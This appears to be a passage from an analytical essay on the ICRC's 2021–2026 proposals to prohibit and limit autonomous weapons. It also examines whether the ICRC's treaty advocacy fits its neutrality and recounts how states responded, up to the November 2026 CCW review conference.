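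The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short advocacy paper from June, answers the promise of precision differently, arguing that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to distrust such promises in general, but it is weak evidence about autonomy because the ICRC does not separate the harm caused by autonomous weapons from the harm caused by other weapons.

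### Two prohibitions and four kinds of limit

The ICRC did not label each of its 2021 proposals as old or new law, but its reasoning implies roughly the following division.

| Proposal | What it would mean | Restates or adds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit unpredictable weapons | No weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Mostly restates the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and makes clearer which weapons it covers |
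| Prohibit anti-personnel weapons | No autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force to people | Adds a ban that applies even where a particular use might be lawful |
| Limit targets | Only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships | Adds: IHL also permits attacks on objects that are military through use, purpose or location |
| Limit duration, area and scale | Only as long, as wide and as many strikes as the user can assess | Mostly spells out what the user's existing duties imply |
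| Limit situations of use | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Adds: IHL permits some attacks that endanger civilians |
| Require human supervision | A person can monitor the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off | Builds on the duty to cancel unlawful attacks, and adds requirements for the weapon's design |

The ICRC made several of these proposals more definite in October 2025. In 2021 it had offered the restrictions on targets and situations as examples of possible limits, but in 2025 it wrote that new rules must include them. It also named likely examples of unpredictable weapons, including certain swarms and weapons that incorporate machine learning. Its legal concern is greatest where, after an attack has begun, the software can change how the weapon selects targets.

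It became more flexible on supervision. Users must be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and where they cannot, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. This leaves some room for weapons that operate out of contact with their users.

None of this amounts to a total ban. A navy, for example, could keep using its missile-defence guns while observing all four limits. Human Rights Watch's headline presented the ICRC as backing a ban, and its article opened by saying that the ICRC wanted governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The article then accurately refers to rules that would "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the ICRC said that its aim was "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

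Another objection is that rules for one technology soon go out of date. The lawyer Charles Dunlap raised it in 2021, in his introduction to Cox's *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban*. He argued that engineers may have solved the original problem by the time states agree on a rule. The rule could then keep a safer weapon off the battlefield, and soldiers might lose respect for the law.

The ICRC's drafting partly avoids this. Its definition depends on how a weapon functions, not on any particular technology. The ban on unpredictable weapons would also stop applying to a type of software once users could understand and predict its effects. But the anti-personnel ban would still apply even if a weapon became better than any soldier at recognising surrender, so Dunlap's objection is a strong one against that ban.

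The ICRC argues that early bans work best, as with blinding lasers, and that the laser ban did not stop armies from developing lasers for use against equipment. It also says its proposed ban would match present practice, since armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, apart from anti-personnel mines. There is some doubt about this, because Human Rights Watch cites a UN report that Kargu-2 loitering munitions "hunted down" fighters in Libya. However, this wording does not establish that the weapons chose the fighters on their own.

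Cox makes the more basic objection that states negotiate to preserve their armies' effectiveness, while the ICRC sees the law of war mainly as a way to limit suffering. A state may want a weapon that kills more enemies while keeping its own soldiers at a distance, and the ICRC may find the same weapon unacceptable. This helps explain why states resist the proposals that go beyond existing law, but it does not show that the proposals are wrong.

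### The same weapon over the sea and over a town

Suppose an army has a loitering weapon whose target profile matches armoured troop carriers, and the army expects the enemy to land amphibious carriers on a beach. It launches the weapon to fly for twenty minutes over a narrow strip of water that has been closed to shipping and fishing. The weapon is limited to one strike, and an operator watches the video feed and can call off the strike.

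This use would probably satisfy all four limits. Armoured carriers are military objectives by nature. The time, area and number of strikes are limited enough for the user to foresee what could happen, no civilians are present, and the operator can intervene. The anti-personnel ban would not apply, because the profile represents a vehicle, although the strike would probably kill the people inside.

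The next day the army launches the same weapon for six hours over a town the enemy has occupied. It allows ten strikes and widens the profile to include the lorries the enemy is using to move troops.

- **Targets:** The lorries are military objectives only while the enemy uses them, so the wider profile breaks this limit. It could also match similar lorries in which civilians are fleeing. Going back to the narrower profile would solve this problem but not the others.
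- **Duration, area and scale:** A carrier may be alone at noon and beside a queue for bread at three. The user cannot assess ten possible strikes over six hours in any detail. The ICRC has proposed no maximum number of hours, so states would have to decide where the limit lies.
- **Situation of use:** Civilians live in the town, so this limit alone rules out the operation.
- **Supervision:** Buildings may block the data link, and the operator may have only seconds to notice a child near the vehicle. Having a button to cancel the strike would not be enough if there is no time to use it.

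Under existing IHL, the commander could narrow the profile again and argue that each strike on a carrier would be proportionate. Some lawyers would accept this argument. Under the ICRC's proposed treaty, it would fail because the weapon is in a town. The army could still attack the carriers there, but a person would have to choose each one.

Trabucco and Heller oppose a ban but suggest something close to the first of these limits. They write that where machines cannot reliably distinguish targets, armies could let them attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. They accept that this would make the weapons less effective.

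### The working paper of August 2026

By August 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had a draft report with elements for a possible treaty, including a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and detailed measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts these elements as a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations. The ICRC had been flexible about the wording on control, writing in March 2024 that the principle should guide a treaty even if the text did not list "human control" as a requirement.

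But the draft had two gaps that the ICRC thought any final treaty must fill. It did not prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts had. The ICRC proposed a provision for each. The first would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines, as well as weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict use to "military objectives by nature".

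The ICRC also gave new reasons for the anti-personnel ban, which its 2025 paper had left aside. If armies develop these weapons, police forces may use them too. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whatever matches its profile would probably not meet that standard. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons. These arguments do not depend on how well the weapon identifies combatants, so they hold up better than the argument from error if the technology improves.

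The paper is also unusually direct in calling for new law. The ICRC wrote that a treaty should strengthen the legal framework "beyond existing IHL" where necessary, and that without the ICRC's additions the text would risk merely restating IHL. It made the same point to delegates in 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. Both missing provisions would clearly add to the law, while much of what the draft kept clarifies it. States had apparently found it easier to agree on what IHL already requires than on anything further.

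The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Three months later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) still argued for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

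## Treaty advocacy by a neutral organisation, and how states have responded

By August 2026 the ICRC was asking for rules that Russia and the United States openly opposed. It also depends on governments like these for its daily work. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, it carries letters between prisoners of war and their families, which it can do only while both sides allow it. This raises the question of whether a neutral organisation should press for a treaty at all.

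### The mandate and the principle of neutrality

The ICRC's mandate to work on new law comes from the Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which the ICRC, the national societies and the states party to the Geneva Conventions adopted together in 1986. Under the Statutes, the ICRC works for the faithful application of IHL, spreads knowledge of it and prepares "any development thereof". This is roughly what people mean when they call the ICRC the guardian of IHL. It has no power to enforce the law, but it can remind governments of their duties, consult experts and propose better rules.

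The same Statutes also require the Movement to be neutral. It may not take sides in hostilities or engage in "controversies of a political, racial, religious or ideological nature". Neutrality matters in practice because a soldier who thinks the ICRC favours the enemy may not let its staff through a checkpoint.

The objection has to rest on the ban on political controversies, because asking every state for a treaty is not taking sides in hostilities. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law, and the ICRC has publicly agreed with some of them. A treaty could also affect armies unequally. If one side in a war had plenty of drone pilots, while the other had few and relied on weapons that find enemy soldiers without an operator, the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would weaken the second side more, even if it bound both.

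The ICRC can reply that it makes the same request to every state and that states themselves gave it the task. Governments usually disagree about new rules of war before they negotiate them. If the ICRC had to avoid every subject on which they disagreed, it could hardly prepare any important development of the law. Existing IHL also affects the parties to a war unequally. The rule that fighters must distinguish themselves from civilians is harder for guerrillas to follow than for regular armies, but the ICRC remains neutral when it defends that rule.

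I find this reply convincing as a defence of proposing rules.

It is a weaker defence of setting governments a deadline or asking them to back a particular resolution, because "preparing" new law could mean only drafting texts and consulting experts, as the ICRC did before 2021.

### Lasers, mines and nuclear weapons

The ICRC had asked for new weapons treaties before. It brought experts together to study blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991 and then argued for a ban, which states adopted by consensus in 1995. The blinding-laser case is a weak test of the ICRC's neutrality, because the big military powers eventually agreed to the ban.

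Anti-personnel mines are a better test. In February 1994 Cornelio Sommaruga, then the ICRC's president, called for a worldwide ban on the mines, which many armies still used. The ICRC ran a public media campaign in 1995. When a 1996 revision of the CCW tightened the restrictions on mines but did not ban them, the ICRC supported the states that went on to write a ban outside the convention. It kept its campaign separate from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. China, Russia and the United States never joined the resulting treaty.

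Treaty advocacy is hardest to reconcile with neutrality when it concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, Sommaruga's successor, asked governments to negotiate a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate them. The request was highly political, since a nuclear-armed state that agreed would have to give up what it regards as the basis of its defence. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a UN conference that no nuclear-armed state attended.

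The ICRC also promotes treaties more quietly. In a progress report on weapons, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2017) described bilateral talks in which the ICRC encouraged states to join the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports.

By 2021 the ICRC had been calling for contested treaties on weapons for over 25 years. It is hard to identify a government that stopped cooperating with it for this reason, though such a government might give a different explanation. These precedents support the ICRC's reading of its mandate, but they can't show how much goodwill it has lost through its advocacy.

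### Advocacy without a vote

Neutrality affects how the ICRC makes its case. It has stayed outside the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though its staff speak at events held by the campaign's members. It also normally raises suspected violations privately with the party concerned, because it could lose access to the people it is trying to help if it made a public accusation. The ICRC (2024) told a conference in Vienna that it could not ignore allegations that armies were using autonomous weapons in current conflicts, but that the allegations were difficult to verify. A year later, in a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the ICRC (2025) referred to the weapons' "increasing use" on the battlefield as a fact, without attributing it to a particular army.

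In its 2021 position, the ICRC wrote that common policy standards and guidance on good practice could complement new legal rules. It does not accept such measures as a substitute for a treaty, but they give it something to discuss with governments that reject one.

The ICRC is an observer at the CCW. It can speak and submit papers but cannot vote or block a decision, so it depends on the parties to give it time. Their annual meeting in 2025 left little time for anyone to speak. It lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of WILPF.

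The ICRC's written paper for that meeting is one of the clearer examples of it taking a position in a dispute between governments. The ICRC agreed with 39 parties that the expert group's draft was ready to be a basis for negotiations, and it urged all 128 parties to begin them in 2026. This can be defended as a judgement about the quality of a legal text, which is within the ICRC's expertise, but whether to start negotiating was also the main political question.

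### The joint appeals with the UN Secretary-General

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked world leaders, in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and finish by 2026. On 25 August 2026, with no negotiations under way, they renewed the appeal. They asked governments to show "political courage" and called the November review conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that Guterres and Spoljaric had not asked for a blanket ban.

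Both appeals address all states and criticise none by name, but they strain the ICRC's neutrality more than its 2021 recommendation did, partly because the ICRC made them jointly with the UN. The UN is a political organisation whose Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars. The ICRC usually takes care to distinguish itself from the UN, and fighters who regard the UN as an enemy may not see the difference when the two appeal together.

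The joint appeal's wording is also looser than the ICRC's own. In 2023 the two leaders wrote that international law should prohibit machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement", a phrase Guterres had used for years. Taken literally, this would prohibit an autonomous weapon that strikes tanks and kills their crews, which the ICRC wants only to restrict. Elsewhere in the appeal, the leaders ask for restrictions on weapons that would not be prohibited, so the phrase was probably a compromise over language rather than a new ICRC position.

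Guterres and Spoljaric also warned in 2023 that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for going to war, and in 2026 that weapons which make war easier to wage would undermine peace. The ICRC generally avoids judging whether a state should fight, but it had already mentioned the danger of escalation in 2021, and promoting lasting peace is among the Movement's aims. Still, the decision to go to war is further from its legal expertise than the rules on attack.

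Others could also use the 2026 deadline. The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots cited the 2023 appeal when it asked states to vote for a UN resolution that autumn. *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that several delegates repeated the 2026 target two years later. The ICRC can't control how others use its statements, but a date makes it easier to portray governments that miss it as failing a humanitarian duty.

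### First reactions and UN votes, 2021 to 2026

The first reactions to the ICRC's May 2021 announcement mostly followed existing positions. Human Rights Watch welcomed it the next day, while the military lawyers Cox and Dunlap criticised it. Campaigners had gained an ally that governments could not easily dismiss as partisan, but the governments that opposed a treaty continued to oppose one.

At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the parties agreed to keep meeting but did not agree to work towards a treaty. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, wrote that the result fell "shockingly short" of what was needed, and pointed out that 68 states had called for a legal instrument. It thought the only way forward was now outside the CCW. In July 2022, the ICRC was still asking states for "immediate, concrete steps" towards binding rules.

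Supporters of a treaty had more success at the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the big military powers. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. In 2025, 156 states voted for another resolution in the committee. In it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), they asked the CCW's parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

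On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and asked them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. In June, the ICRC had asked for a resolution of this kind. Almost the same number of states had voted in favour in the committee's 2023 vote, but they had included the United States, whose consent the CCW needed.

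The 163 states that voted for negotiations on an "instrument" did not necessarily all support a treaty, since an instrument need not be legally binding. Three weeks later, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. That is still most of the convention's 128 parties. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind the CCW, and it decides by consensus, so a majority of any size is not enough.

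### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for what the expert group should do next. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compares those proposals with the outcome.

| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Timetable | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
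| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Schialer was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, so his draft was an attempt to find a text the parties could accept, not simply Peru's national position.

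European governments were divided. France and Germany were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. This was a change for France, which had not supported new law in 2015. Britain did not join the call.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The rules normally set out when observers may speak. Without them, the ICRC and campaign groups had less assurance of being heard, and the parties held the final negotiations in private.

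Løvold, whose newsletter is published by a group that wants a treaty, describes how the mandate became weaker. Most states initially backed Schialer's proposal. During the last night they gave up the guaranteed protocol, then the "presumption of a protocol", and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they were still offering to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

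Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Russia did so in the last few hours, but according to Løvold, the majority had already dropped its demand for a treaty by then, hoping to satisfy both the United States and Russia.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will write an instrument setting out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing. In 2028 it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements of an instrument. But the group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a treaty. Even a protocol might not bind all 128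 parties, since only 111 states had joined the one on blinding lasers by May 2026.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC, according to 日本時事新聞, called the conference a missed opportunity on 21 November and regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It repeated its call for a treaty and took some encouragement from the large majority in favour of negotiations.

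Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere". The ICRC supported such a move over mines, but the Japanese report includes no similar call this time. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could come sooner, though probably without Russia and the United States. On 24 November the ICRC's president took the issue to the UN Security Council, where both countries are permanent members. In the title of the speech, *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), Spoljaric called for warfare to stay within "the limits of human control". The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027.
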